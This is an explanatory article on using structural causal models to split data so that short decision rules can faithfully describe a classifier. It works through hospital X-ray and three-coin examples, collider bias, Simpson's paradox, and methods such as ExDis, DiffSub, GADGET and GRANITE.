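# Using structural causal models to partition data when explaining a classifier's decisions

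## What does it mean to explain a classifier by splitting its data with a causal model?

A classifier is a function that takes a list of features, such as a patient's age and temperature, and outputs a category, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Many classifiers, especially neural networks, are too complicated for people to understand their behaviour by reading their parameters. One way to explain such a classifier is to find a short rule that gives the same outputs. Often no single short rule does this for the whole dataset, but different short rules work for different parts of it. A structural causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each variable in the data is generated, can be used to choose those parts.

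No single standard method goes by this name. Researchers have approached the problem through regional explanation, which means looking for groups of inputs that a model treats alike; invariant prediction, looking for relationships that hold in every setting; environment inference, trying to recover settings that nobody recorded; and causal abstraction, matching a network's internal computation to a simpler causal model. Their results are not interchangeable, and many of the theorems concern how the world produces the true category, while a classifier may produce its output quite differently.

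Splitting the data allows explanations that cover more than a single case but less than the whole model. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts daily ridership for a bike-sharing scheme. A global explanation, which covers the whole model, might be that warm weather raises ridership, but this is too coarse if temperature stops mattering in pouring rain. A local explanation covers a single day, for instance that a temperature of 75 degrees added 60 to the forecast, and doesn't show whether temperature matters on any other day. A regional explanation covers part of the data, for instance that temperature raises the forecast at weekends and plays less of a role on weekdays.

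### A small causal model of a hospital

Take four yes-or-no facts about a patient who comes in for a chest X-ray: whether the patient is over 65 (A), has pneumonia (Y), has a fever (F), and had the X-ray at the bedside with a portable machine instead of the fixed one in the radiology room (M). A structural causal model, or SCM, gives each of them an equation:

- A := U_A
- Y := f_Y(A, U_Y)
- F := f_F(Y, U_F)
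- M := f_M(Y, U_M)

Each equation, usually called a mechanism, sets one variable from its direct causes and a noise term U, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The model includes an equation for M because very ill patients cannot walk to the fixed machine. The sign := marks a one-way assignment. For example, pneumonia causes fever, but cooling the patient does not cure pneumonia. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, here A → Y, Y → F and Y → M. In the standard form, set out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), the noise terms are independent of one another. If two of them were dependent, some further variable ought to explain the dependence, and the model would be missing that variable.

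An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. It can be drastic, as when a hospital orders bedside X-rays for everyone and M becomes the constant 1, or mild, as when staff use the portable machine a little more often. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital or a year, whose data come from the same SCM after some set of interventions. *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting* (2026) and Patel's *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) both use this definition. According to Schölkopf and colleagues, whenever two settings produce differently distributed data, at least one mechanism has changed between them.

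For example, *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* lists case mix and the choice between portable and fixed machines among the ways hospitals differ. In the SCM above, a hospital with older patients has a different equation for A, and one with a different X-ray practice has a different equation for M.

To illustrate the effect of such a change with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of the patients at each of two hospitals have pneumonia. The first hospital uses the portable machine for 90% of its pneumonia patients and 10% of the others, so 69% of its portable X-rays (0.18 out of 0.26) come from patients with pneumonia. The second hospital uses the portable machine for everyone, so the figure there is 20%. M is a spurious feature because it predicts pneumonia in the first hospital's data but doesn't cause it, so the association can disappear elsewhere.

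### The causes of the label and the causes of the decision

The label Y is the true outcome, and the decision Ŷ is the classifier's output, which may differ from Y. Adding the classifier to the causal model takes one more equation, Ŷ := f(A, F, M), or in general Ŷ := f(X), with an arrow into Ŷ from every feature that f uses. *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (Blöbaum and Shimizu, 2017) draws the graph this way, and *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) writes the same equation. For classifiers that randomise, *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) adds a noise term. Unlike the model's other mechanisms, this one doesn't have to be estimated from data, because whoever holds the classifier can run it on any input.

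Suppose that training at the first hospital produced a very crude classifier f, whose decision is simply M. It is right for 90% of the patients there. In the causal model, age is the only cause of pneumonia apart from noise, and the machine is the only direct cause of the decision. Moving a patient from the fixed machine to the portable one therefore flips the decision without changing the patient's lungs. At the second hospital, the same classifier outputs "pneumonia" for everybody and is right for 20% of patients.

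Real classifiers have faults of this kind. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists patient positioning and text annotations among the non-pathological predictors that radiology models pick up. *RoentMod* intervened on the inputs by adding one pathology to chest X-rays that had no findings. Existing models then gave higher probabilities for other pathologies as well.

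A feature's importance to a predictor can be higher or lower than its effect on the outcome. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses five small SCMs to compare how much a feature mattered to a tree-based predictor with how much manipulating it would change the outcome. Features that the outcome causes, alone or jointly with another variable, were important for prediction, although manipulating them would not change the outcome. A cause that acts wholly through an intermediate variable had a large effect but little importance, because the predictor already had the intermediate variable. The gap is wider for images. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the features always cause the prediction, but it rarely makes sense to treat them as causes of the true attribute, as if pixels caused pneumonia.

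Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts requests for explanation by whether they concern the SCM of the world, such as why most successful applicants are male, or the SCM of the model, such as what a network's weights do. An answer to one kind of question can be badly wrong as an answer to the other. Britton recalls a study of pneumonia risk in which a rule-based model counted asthma as protective. Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatics in the records had done well because doctors treated them aggressively. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" described the model correctly but would be wrong as a claim about the disease. It was useful because it exposed the model's fault, which an explanation adjusted to fit the medical facts would have hidden.

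"Cause of the decision" is also ambiguous because one can change either a feature in the world or the value given to the classifier. If a patient had been older, pneumonia would have been more likely, and so would a bedside X-ray and a decision of "pneumonia". But entering a higher age has no effect on a classifier that outputs M. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) formally distinguishes an object's true features from the algorithm's inputs. The inputs then cause the output regardless of how the features are causally related outside the computer. Blöbaum and Shimizu consider changes in the world. In their example, a classifier puts a large weight on the dose of a medicine, and raising the dose may also raise the patient's heart rate and blood pressure.

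A toy case from Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models*, shows that an input's effect on a model's output can depend on how the inputs cause one another. Let W1 and W2 be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the model output W2. If neither input causes the other, flipping W1 does not change the output. But if W2 is generated as W1 × V, where V is independent of W1 and also equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, flipping W1 flips the output. The model and the joint distribution of W1 and W2 are the same in both cases.

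A rule for the classifier describes f, so the relevant changes are changes to the input. Chen and Bhatia (2024), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, count a feature as a direct cause of the prediction exactly when changing it, with every other feature held fixed, can change the distribution of the output. They prove that observational data are enough to determine whether a feature is a direct cause, provided every combination of feature values has positive probability. In their medical example, a model predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. Anyone reasoning from the ordinary causal graph of the illness will wrongly conclude that changing the prescription would not affect the prediction.

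### Three coins

Let X1, X2 and X3 be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1. The classifier outputs X1 when X3 = 0 and X2 when X3 = 1.

| X1 | X2 | Decision when X3 = 0 | Decision when X3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A decision rule is a short, readable condition on the features that reproduces the classifier's decisions on a stated set of inputs. Its fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the rule and the classifier give the same output. Fidelity doesn't depend on the true labels, so a rule can have perfect fidelity to a classifier that is wrong half the time. Some writers, including Bjøru and colleagues, use "fidelity" more loosely to mean that an explanation of any kind accurately reflects the model's behaviour.

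A rule that doesn't use X3 must give one answer for each pair of values of X1 and X2. When the two coins agree, which happens half the time, the decision is their common value and the rule can match it. When they disagree, the decision is 0 for one value of X3 and 1 for the other, so the rule is right half the time whatever it outputs. The best possible fidelity is therefore 1/2 + 1/4, or 75%. Four different rules reach it: "output X1", "output X2", "output 1 if both are 1" and "output 1 if either is 1". These rules are incompatible accounts of the classifier, but their fidelity is equal, so it can't be used to choose between them.

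Splitting the inputs on X3 removes the difficulty. The rule "output X1" has a fidelity of 100% in the part where X3 = 0, and "output X2" does in the part where X3 = 1. The choice of feature matters, because splitting on X1 instead gains nothing. In the part where X1 = 0, the decision is 1 only if X2 and X3 are both 1, and no one-feature rule has a fidelity above 75%. The same limit holds in the part where X1 = 1.

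X3 is also easy to miss because, taken alone, it carries no information about the decision, which equals 1 half the time for either value of X3. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the same point with two fair coins and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each coin is independent of the outcome unless the value of the other is known. An analyst who screened features by their individual association with the decision would discard X3, the one feature to split on.

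High fidelity within each part is easy to achieve if the inputs can be split in any way. A constant rule is perfect in each part when the inputs are split by the classifier's decision, or when each of the eight inputs is its own part, but neither split explains anything. Britton asks that a region have a succinct description. For a decision rule, a reader should also be able to check that description without running the classifier. The description "X3 = 0" meets both requirements.

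This example does not need an SCM, because with three features one can try every split. With three hundred features, an SCM can narrow the search to variables whose mechanisms are known to differ between settings. These variables are only candidates, because a change in a mechanism need not coincide with any boundary in f.

### Splitting by environment, by region or by computation

The parts of a split never overlap, but splits differ in what they divide. A split by environment divides the records, for example by hospital, so the same input (the same combination of feature values) may well occur in more than one part. A split by region divides the input space, as the split on X3 did, so an input always belongs to the same part wherever it came from. The third kind of split groups inputs by what the classifier computes on the way to its decision.

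The difference between environment and region matters because a frozen classifier, one that has finished training, computes the same function everywhere. Suppose X3 equals 1 for 10% of the patients at one hospital and for 90% at another, while X1 and X2 remain fair coins at both. "Output X1" then has a fidelity of 95% at the first hospital, and "output X2" has 95% at the second. The rules differ because each summarizes the more common kind of patient at its hospital, not because the classifier switches from X1 to X2. For a patient with X1 = 1, X2 = 0 and X3 = 1, the rules give 1 at the first hospital and 0 at the second, but the classifier outputs 0 at both. Splitting on X3, unlike splitting by hospital, restricts the function itself, and each of the two restricted functions is simpler than the whole.

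Importance scores can mislead in the same way. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature functionally relevant if f depends on it, which is a property of f alone. Many common scores also depend on the data. Janzing and colleagues take the function f(x1, x2) = x1 and data in which two binary features are always equal. One version of the Shapley value, a method of sharing out a model's output among its features, then gives the second feature a score of plus or minus 1/4, even though f does not depend on it. In an environment where the two features are independent fair coin flips, the same calculation gives it a score of zero, although f is unchanged.

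An environment split is also a region split only when the environments' supports, the sets of inputs that occur in each with positive probability, do not overlap. If the first hospital had only patients with X3 = 0 and the second only patients with X3 = 1, the two splits would coincide. Patel notes that interventions can separate supports in this way, and that it is meaningful to ask whether a relationship stays the same across environments only where their supports overlap. These two hospitals would have no shared inputs on which to make that comparison.

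Splitting the data by computation requires examining the classifier's internal values. Karimi treats a deterministic neural network as an SCM in its own right, with the layers and outputs as its variables. The input fixes all of their values, so grouping inputs by an internal value also yields regions of the input space, but the boundaries depend on how the classifier works as well as on what it outputs. For example, two circuits for the three-coin classifier divide the inputs differently, even though no test that only compares inputs with outputs can distinguish them. One uses X3 as a switch, outputting X1 if X3 = 0 and X2 if X3 = 1, which divides the inputs into two parts. The other computes two intermediate values, "X1 = 1 and X3 = 0" and "X2 = 1 and X3 = 1", and outputs 1 if either holds. These values divide the inputs into three parts, according to which of the two holds or whether neither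 does, and the decision is constant within each part.

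## Where does a causal model say the data should be split?

A causal graph helps to shortlist variables to split the data on, and to rule out any that would make a feature look relevant to the decision when the classifier doesn't use it. The graph can't show where the classifier's behaviour changes.

### Drawing up the shortlist

The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw the causal graph of the features and the label, and add the decision Ŷ with an arrow from every feature that the classifier takes as input.
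2. Add an environment variable E, such as the hospital, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism differs between environments.
3. List as candidates E itself, the variables that E points to, and any variable that causes several features at once.
4. Strike out the label, the decision, everything downstream of either, and any other candidate that is a common effect of two variables in the graph.

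In the hospital example, the hospital variable E has an arrow to age, because one hospital has older patients, and an arrow to the X-ray machine, because the hospitals use it differently. Pneumonia is also on the list, since it causes both fever and bedside X-rays. The last step removes pneumonia and the machine, leaving hospital and age.

Splitting on the machine fails because the choice of machine is an effect of both pneumonia and the hospital's practice. The two hospitals differ only in how they use the machine, so across all patients, the hospital does not predict pneumonia. But among portable X-rays, the share with pneumonia is 69% at the first hospital and 20% at the second, so splitting on the machine makes the hospital predictive of the disease.

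The data can be split by hospital, E, only if nothing in the graph points to E. If doctors refer the sickest patients to the second hospital, then the hospital is partly an effect of pneumonia and must also be ruled out. If nobody recorded the environments, E is missing and the analyst must learn a split from the data.

A variable that survives is safe to split on, but the split may not be useful. In the three-coin example, none of the coins has a cause within the graph, yet splitting on X3 makes the classifier simple while splitting on X1 doesn't help. The analyst still has to try splitting on each surviving variable and compare the fidelity of the rules in each part.

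### Common causes and common effects

The last step of the procedure rests on a rule about paths, which are sequences of arrows followed in either direction. Martin and Haufe (2026) give the standard version in *cc-Shapley*. Association can flow along a chain, X → Z → Y, or a fork, X ← Z → Y, unless Z is held fixed. It can flow through a collider, X → Z ← Y, only if Z, or something Z causes, is held fixed. Splitting the data on Z fixes its value within each part, so splitting on a common cause removes an association that existed only because of that cause, while splitting on a common effect creates one.

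Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and the classifier outputs X1. In the unsplit data, the chance of a positive decision is 1/2 whatever X2 is. If we split the data on C, which equals 1 when at least one coin is 1, the part where C = 1 contains three equally likely cases: only X1 is 1, only X2 is 1, or both are. In this part, the chance of a positive decision is 1 when X2 = 0, because X1 must then be 1, and 1/2 when X2 = 1. X2 therefore appears to lower the chance of a positive decision, although the classifier doesn't use X2.

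The split doesn't change the classifier, so "output X1" still has a fidelity of 100% in both parts. Where C = 1, the best rule that uses only X2 is right two-thirds of the time, no better than always answering 1. An analyst who searches rules that include X1 will therefore find the right one. The mistake comes from ranking features by their association with the decision, or from working with records that omit X1. The analyst could expose the mistake by flipping X2 while holding X1 fixed and running the classifier again.

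Sometimes the data arrive already split in this way. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives Berkson's paradox as an example. Two diseases are independent in the population, and either is enough to put someone in hospital. Among hospital patients the diseases are negatively correlated, because a patient who has one could have been admitted without having the other. A dataset of inpatients is one part of a split on admission, even if the analyst doesn't think of it that way.

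Splitting on common causes is usually safe, but a variable can resemble a common cause without being one. *Regression and Causality* (2020) includes a path of the form X ← L1 → L2 ← U → Y. Here L2 correlates with X through L1 and with Y through U, and it may well precede both, so many analysts would adjust for it. But L2 is a collider, so splitting on it opens a path between X and Y that was closed. A genuine common cause can also be a collider on some other path, and splitting on it may then require splitting on another variable to close that path again.

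Splitting on variables downstream of the decision causes problems for the same reason. Suppose a hospital gives antibiotics whenever the classifier outputs "pneumonia" or the patient has a fever. Among the treated patients, everyone without a fever has a positive decision, so fever seems to make a positive decision less likely. If the hospital relied on the classifier alone, splitting on antibiotics would split the patients by decision, and the rule in each part would be a constant.

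Splitting the data on the label can make the label's causes correlated, because the label is their common effect. If smoking and age both caused pneumonia, younger pneumonia patients would tend to be smokers, because age would be less likely to account for their illness. Among these patients, a classifier that uses only age would then appear to respond to smoking. Splitting on a later laboratory result that reveals the label would have much the same effect.

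An association produced by a collider can mislead, but it can also describe a classifier correctly, as in an example from Martin and Haufe. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading is 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise, where diabetes is 0 or 1. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes, which 15% of patients have, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 130 after an intake of 30 implies a 97% chance of diabetes. After an intake of 100, the same reading implies a chance below 0.1%, because the carbohydrates account for the high reading.

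Ordinary Shapley values consequently give carbohydrates a negative relevance to diabetes, which wrongly suggests that eating more of them protects against the disease. Martin and Haufe modify the calculation to intervene on the glucose reading instead of conditioning on it. The intervention cuts the arrows into glucose, so carbohydrates get no importance. This is correct for diabetes itself but would be wrong for a good classifier, which uses carbohydrate intake to interpret the glucose reading. *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) notes that a predictive model may condition on a collider to become more accurate. The classifier's decision rule should therefore lower the predicted risk when carbohydrate intake is higher at a given glucose reading.

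### When the graph is in dispute

All this assumes that the analyst knows which way the arrows point. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, work through a series of graphs in which adding a variable to a regression helps or harms. The difficulty is knowing which graph applies. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, gives the general rule that, to estimate a total effect, the variables held fixed must block every non-causal path between cause and outcome and must not include variables on the causal path or their descendants. Okubo stresses that saying a given variable satisfies this rule is a claim about the world, which the data alone don't establish.

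Okubo proposes writing down the rival graphs and reporting the results separately under each. One application is the wage premium for union members, where people disagree about whether occupation and industry influence union membership or result from it. The premium looked fragile when estimates from every possible set of control variables were pooled, because the average estimate was only 1.05 times its total standard error, against a conventional threshold of 2, and one estimate in five was negative. But under each of six candidate graphs, the controls permitted by that graph gave a positive and statistically significant premium. Under a seventh graph, no set of controls in the data was adequate, so the conclusion still depends on which graphs one is willing to consider.

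If two radiologists disagree about whether the choice of machine precedes the diagnosis or follows from it, the analyst can draw both graphs and check whether each supports the proposed data split, rather than hide the disagreement by averaging over it.

### Simpson's paradox

Splitting on a common cause can reverse an association. Suppose a classifier outputs "pneumonia" when at least two of three facts hold: the patient is over 65, has a fever, and had a bedside X-ray. Leave pneumonia itself aside, and let age affect the other two facts directly. Of 100 patients over 65, 10 have a fever and 80% had a bedside X-ray. Of 100 younger patients, 90 have a fever and 20% had a bedside X-ray. Within each age group, fever and the machine are independent. These are the positive decisions:

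| Patients | With fever | Without fever |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| 65 or under | 18 of 90 (20%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| All | 28 of 100 (28%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Patients with a fever are much less likely to get a positive decision in the dataset as a whole, but 20 percentage points more likely within each age group. The comparison within age groups reflects the classifier better, since adding a fever can never turn its output from positive to negative. The totals mislead because most of the feverish patients are young, and it is harder for a young patient to get a positive decision. Splitting on age also makes the classifier easy to describe, since the rule is "fever or bedside X-ray" for patients over 65 and "fever and bedside X-ray" for the rest, both with a fidelity of 100%.

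This reversal is Simpson's paradox. Karl Pearson pointed it out in 1899 and George Yule in 1903, but the name comes from a short 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox*.

Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, distinguish two sources of the paradox. One is imbalance in a common cause, such as age in the table, where the groups agree with one another but disagree with the total. In their example, 60% of patients in hospital with COVID-19 had been vaccinated, although the vaccine was 91.8% effective against severe illness in people under 50 and 85.2% effective in people over 50. Older people were more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall severely ill. The other source is a difference in effects between groups. If a training course helps older workers and harms younger ones, the groups disagree with each other, and the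 overall figure may describe neither, even if age had no influence on who took the course.

The algorithm takes a treatment, an outcome and a set of variables to split on, and deals with the two sources in turn. The first stage looks for splits that make treated and untreated people alike in their other characteristics. At each node, it chooses the split that leaves the smallest difference between the two groups, weighted by the size of the branches. It measures this difference with a kernel distance, which compares whole distributions and not just averages. Within each balanced part, the second stage looks for subgroups that would do best under opposite treatments. Balancing comes first because any leftover imbalance could be mistaken for a difference in effects.

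Teng and Lin tried this on a well-known dataset about a job-training programme, with 185 participants and a comparison group of 429 people from a separate survey. The programme's estimated overall effect on later earnings was −0.142. The tree split the data on ethnicity and then, among Black people, on earnings before the programme. Participation was very uneven, at 7.8% in the non-Black group, 75% in the Black lower-income group and 47% in the Black higher-income group. The estimated effects in these groups were 1.177, 0.875 and 0.229 respectively.

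All three group estimates are positive, and Teng and Lin conclude that the programme seems to benefit every group. I would not rely on that conclusion, because the 95% confidence intervals for the overall effect and for all three groups include zero. The data are therefore also compatible with the programme having no effect on anyone.

The method also relies on the user to supply only suitable variables. Teng and Lin rule out colliders, because splitting on one would produce spurious sub-group effects, but the algorithm cannot recognise them. One of their own applications uses a borderline variable. In data from a Python programming course, they estimate how the number of worked examples a student studied affects quiz results, and they split weaker students by how fast they worked through the examples. The slower students show the largest benefit, 0.23, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.40.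 But the course software recorded speed while students were studying the examples, so speed may partly result from that studying.

Another weakness is that the first stage chooses one split at a time, so it can miss two variables that matter only in combination, as Teng and Lin acknowledge. A search could miss X3 in the three-coin example in the same way.

### Searching for sub-populations

*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau et al., 2025) presents ExDis, a system that takes a causal graph as input and looks for sub-populations in which some factor affects two groups differently. In a survey of software developers, data and business analysts earned about $10,000 more on average than back-end developers. One explanation ExDis returned was that, among white people aged 25 to 34, having six to eight years of professional coding experience raised the estimated pay of analysts by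 $44,058 and that of back-end developers by $10,552.

ExDis defines sub-populations only by attributes that a person cannot change, such as ethnicity, and draws the explanatory factors from attributes that can change, such as experience. Blau and colleagues say they do this because they want explanations that suggest a remedy. The restriction also excludes many bad splitting variables, since coding experience cannot alter anyone's ethnicity. But it doesn't apply to the two groups being compared. ExDis estimates the effect of experience separately among analysts and among back-end developers, using a graph in which job role influences experience. If experience also influences which role people take, those estimates condition on an effect of experience.

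The search maximises the total difference in effects between the two groups, subject to three constraints. By default, ExDis returns at most five explanations, each must cover at least 5% of the data, and no two sub-populations may have a Jaccard similarity (the number of people in both divided by the number in either) above 0.55. Blau and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so ExDis groups similar candidates and then picks greedily. On three datasets, it reached 55%, 84% and 100% of an exhaustive search's score.

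The overlap limit still allows two sub-populations to share many members, and some people may belong to none, so the sub-populations are not a partition in the strict sense. Having one rule for each part of a strict partition would require forbidding overlap and making the parts cover everybody.

Blau and colleagues also tried different causal graphs. A simple default graph gave scores close to the original ones, while graphs from two automatic discovery algorithms gave more varied scores but largely similar explanations. This is some evidence that small errors in the graph matter little, but graphs that give similar explanations can still share the same wrong arrow.

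*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) is more explicit about when a difference within a subgroup can be interpreted causally. Its method, DiffSub, looks for a readable condition on the features, such as a range of ages and cholesterol levels, under which two populations have very different outcomes. It rewards conditions that cover many people in both populations and penalises "covariate dependence", which is how much the outcome still varies with the features within each population in the subgroup.

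For observational data, a causal reading requires three things:

- **Positivity.** Every combination of features that occurs must have a positive probability of occurring in both populations.
- **A valid back-door set.** The recorded features must block every non-causal path that enters the population variable through an arrow pointing at it.
- **Zero covariate dependence.** Within the sub-group, the features must make no further difference to the outcome in either population.

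Under these conditions, Xu and Vreeken prove that the outcomes in the sub-group are those we would see if people were assigned to a population by intervention. In a randomised trial, random assignment already guarantees this, whatever the covariate dependence. If the population is defined by something like sex or ethnicity, which can influence the features, zero covariate dependence separates the direct effect from the effect through the features. If the population affects the outcome only through the features, no sub-group can have both zero dependence and a difference in outcomes, so finding such a sub-group is evidence of a direct effect.

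On a partly simulated benchmark with known treatment effects, DiffSub had an error of 1.73 with the penalty and 3.77 without it. The dependence will rarely be exactly zero in real data, though. Xu and Vreeken warn that a hidden common cause, or a feature that comes after the treatment, can undermine the causal interpretation. They recommend treating the sub-groups as hypotheses.

### When the outcome is a classifier's decision

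ExDis and DiffSub explain outcomes in data, such as pay or deaths. Using a classifier's decisions as the outcome instead would make some of the hardest assumptions easy to meet. Every arrow into the decision, Ŷ, starts at an input. If the records contain all the inputs, an input and the decision have no hidden common cause, apart from any randomness in the classifier. One can also measure the effect of changing an input by changing it and running the classifier again, instead of estimating it by comparing different people. The graph of the world is still needed to work out what else would change if a person gained six years of experience.

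For a deterministic classifier, zero covariate dependence means that everyone in the sub-group who belongs to the same population gets the same decision, so a rule that mentions only the population has a fidelity of 100%. If the two populations get different decisions in the sub-group and positivity holds, the classifier must take population membership as an input.

Xu and Vreeken's one test on classifiers uses a different outcome, whether a prediction was wrong, which depends on both the decision and the label. They trained two models to predict high incomes and used DiffSub to find where the models' error rates differ. Among people without a PhD and with capital gains between 2,609 and 95,725, logistic regression was wrong 20% of the time and gradient boosting 3%. Two-thirds of this sub-group had high incomes, compared with a quarter of the whole population. The result shows where logistic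 regression is unreliable, but it doesn't show what rule either model follows.

### Selecting features instead of splitting data

A causal graph can also guide the choice of features for a rule. Du, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Discriminant Patterns*, train ensembles of short rules to predict the label and use a partly known graph to separate stable features from unstable ones. The label's direct causes are stable if no intervention changes the label's own mechanism. A feature is unstable if an intervention changes a mechanism on the path between it and the label. Du and colleagues infer stability from the graph and do not test for it across environments.

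In the simulation, the label causes some features directly and others through a hidden variable, and the second environment changes the mechanism of that hidden variable. The training data came 90% from the original environment and 10% from the changed one, with no record of which examples came from which. Half of the test data came from each environment. An ordinary rule ensemble learned to rely on the unstable features. Five of its rules had true positive rates (the share of positive cases a rule correctly identifies) between 0.73 and 0.85 in training, but between 0.11 and 0.20 in testing.

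Those test figures look too low for an even mixture. A rule that catches 73% of the positive cases in the training data must catch at least 70% of those from the original environment, and so at least 35% when half the test cases come from there. The figures probably measure only data from the changed environment, which is where Du and colleagues say the fall happened. The rules did fail there, but the drop over the whole test set must have been smaller.

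To prevent this, Du and colleagues subtract a penalty from a rule's score when it uses unstable features. The penalty is soft, so a rule can still use an unstable feature that is very informative. Five rules from the resulting ensemble had true positive rates of 0.56–0.80 in training and 0.50–0.71 in testing. Their false positive rates rose from 0.08–0.19 in training to 0.18–0.26 in testing. The gains are less clear on real data. Compared with two other methods for handling such shifts, theirs had the highest test accuracy on only one of six real datasets.

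This method does not split the data, and its rules predict the label. Its penalty would defeat the purpose of explaining an existing classifier. If a hospital's classifier relies on the X-ray machine, a faithful rule has to include the machine, and a rule restricted to stable features would describe a better classifier than the one in use.

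## How is the classifier's rule recovered and checked in each part?

After splitting the data, an analyst describes what the classifier does in each part. One approach is to run the classifier on many inputs from the part and fit a short rule, or a curve for each feature, to its outputs. Another is to use the structural causal model to work out how a case would have looked if something about it had been different, and run the classifier on the altered case.

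### Effect curves

An effect curve shows how a model's output changes with one feature. For example, an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the output for one patient's record as temperature varies over its whole range and the other features stay fixed. The average of these curves over all the records is a partial dependence curve. It describes every patient if the ICE curves all have the same shape. If their shapes differ, temperature interacts with some other feature, and the average may not match the effect for any patient.

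*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents GADGET, a method that splits the input space into regions where the curves have nearly the same shape. The user chooses a set S of features whose effects they want to study and a set Z of features to split on. S and Z may be the same. The algorithm then has four steps.

1. For each feature j in S, compute the curve of every record i in the region and shift it so that its mean is zero. This removes differences in height, which come from the other features, and leaves differences in shape. Call the shifted curve h_ij.
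2. Add up the squared distances between the individual curves and their average over all records and all points x on the curve: R_j = Σ_x Σ_i (h_ij(x) − h̄_j(x))². This is zero if feature j has the same effect on everyone in the region.
3. For every feature in Z and every possible threshold, calculate R_j in the two halves that the split would produce, and add up the results over all the features in S.
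4. Make the split with the smallest total, and repeat the procedure inside each half.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that if Z contains every feature that interacts with those in S, enough splits will bring the total to zero. In practice, users stop earlier to keep the number of regions small.

In one simulation, the outcome was 3X1 + X3 when X3 was positive and −3X1 + X3 otherwise, plus noise. A small neural network trained on 500 records learned this relationship well. Its average curve for X1 was almost flat, as if X1 did not matter. GADGET split the data at X3 = −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the variation in the shape of the X1 curves.

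The method also works on the three-coin classifier, which outputs X1 when X3 = 0 and X2 when X3 = 1. With all three coins in both S and Z, the total in step 3 starts at 1/2 per record. Splitting on X1 or X2 reduces it to 1/4, and splitting on X3 reduces it to zero. GADGET therefore splits on X3 first, whereas an ordinary decision tree fitted to the decisions would gain nothing from that split. GADGET finds X3 because it measures how the decision changes when an input changes, and flipping X1 changes the decision only when X3 = 0.

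However, GADGET looks for regions where features act additively, which are not always the regions with the shortest rules. The earlier example classifier outputs "pneumonia" when at least two of three facts hold: the patient is over 65, has a fever, and had a bedside X-ray. If GADGET explains the number of facts that hold, it has no reason to split, because each fact always adds one. If it explains the yes-or-no decision, it keeps splitting even among patients over 65, where the rule is just "fever or bedside X-ray", because fever matters there only for patients without a bedside X-ray. An analyst who wants short rules should therefore stop splitting once a short rule has high fidelity, even if some interaction remains.

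A flexible model can also learn interactions that reflect only noise or correlated features. To screen these out, Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the labels, retrain the model many times, and keep a feature only if its curves vary more in the original model than in the retrained ones. This test requires access to the training data and procedure. It may also be too strict for explaining a frozen classifier, because an interaction learned from noise still affects the decisions.

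### When explanation methods disagree

Effect curves can require predictions for inputs that never occur. When Herbinger and colleagues repeated their simulation with X1 almost equal to X3, a full curve for X1 required predictions for records with a low X1 and a high X3, which were absent from the network's training data. Accumulated local effects, an alternative that uses only small changes around each record's actual value, avoided most of this extrapolation, and GADGET still found roughly the right split with it. For the same network, the regional slopes for X1 were half as steep with Shapley values as with partial dependence, because Shapley values divide the interaction effect between X1 and X3.

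In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) choose regions to minimise such disagreements. They trace the disagreements to two sources, illustrated by the model 3X1X2 + X3 + 2X4, where X2 and X3 are each +1 or −1 and X4 tends to be higher when X3 is. The first is interaction between features. X1 has no effect on average, because X2 is as often negative as positive, but the effect of X1 for an individual record is 3X1X2. Splitting on X2 removes this disagreement, because the effect is then 3X1 throughout one region and −3X1 throughout the other.

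The second source is dependence between features. A method that varies X4 alone gives it an effect of 2X4, while a method that compares records with different values of X4 also attributes part of X3's effect to X4. Splitting the data on X3 makes the two methods agree.

Explanation methods often hide a feature by filling in values from a reference set of records. GRANITE restricts this reference set to the region so that, for example, an explanation of weekend bike rentals doesn't use values from weekdays. It then searches for splits greedily, as GADGET does, but minimises the difference between two explanations.

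The main experiment used models that predict hourly bike rentals. The table shows the disagreement remaining on test data for gradient-boosted trees, as a percentage of the disagreement without splitting. A tree of depth three has at most eight regions.

| Explanations compared | Source of disagreement | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual and average effect curves | Interaction | 30% | 12% | 4% |
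| Importance with and without interactions | Interaction | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Curves from comparing records and from varying one feature | Dependence | 36% | 16% | 11% |
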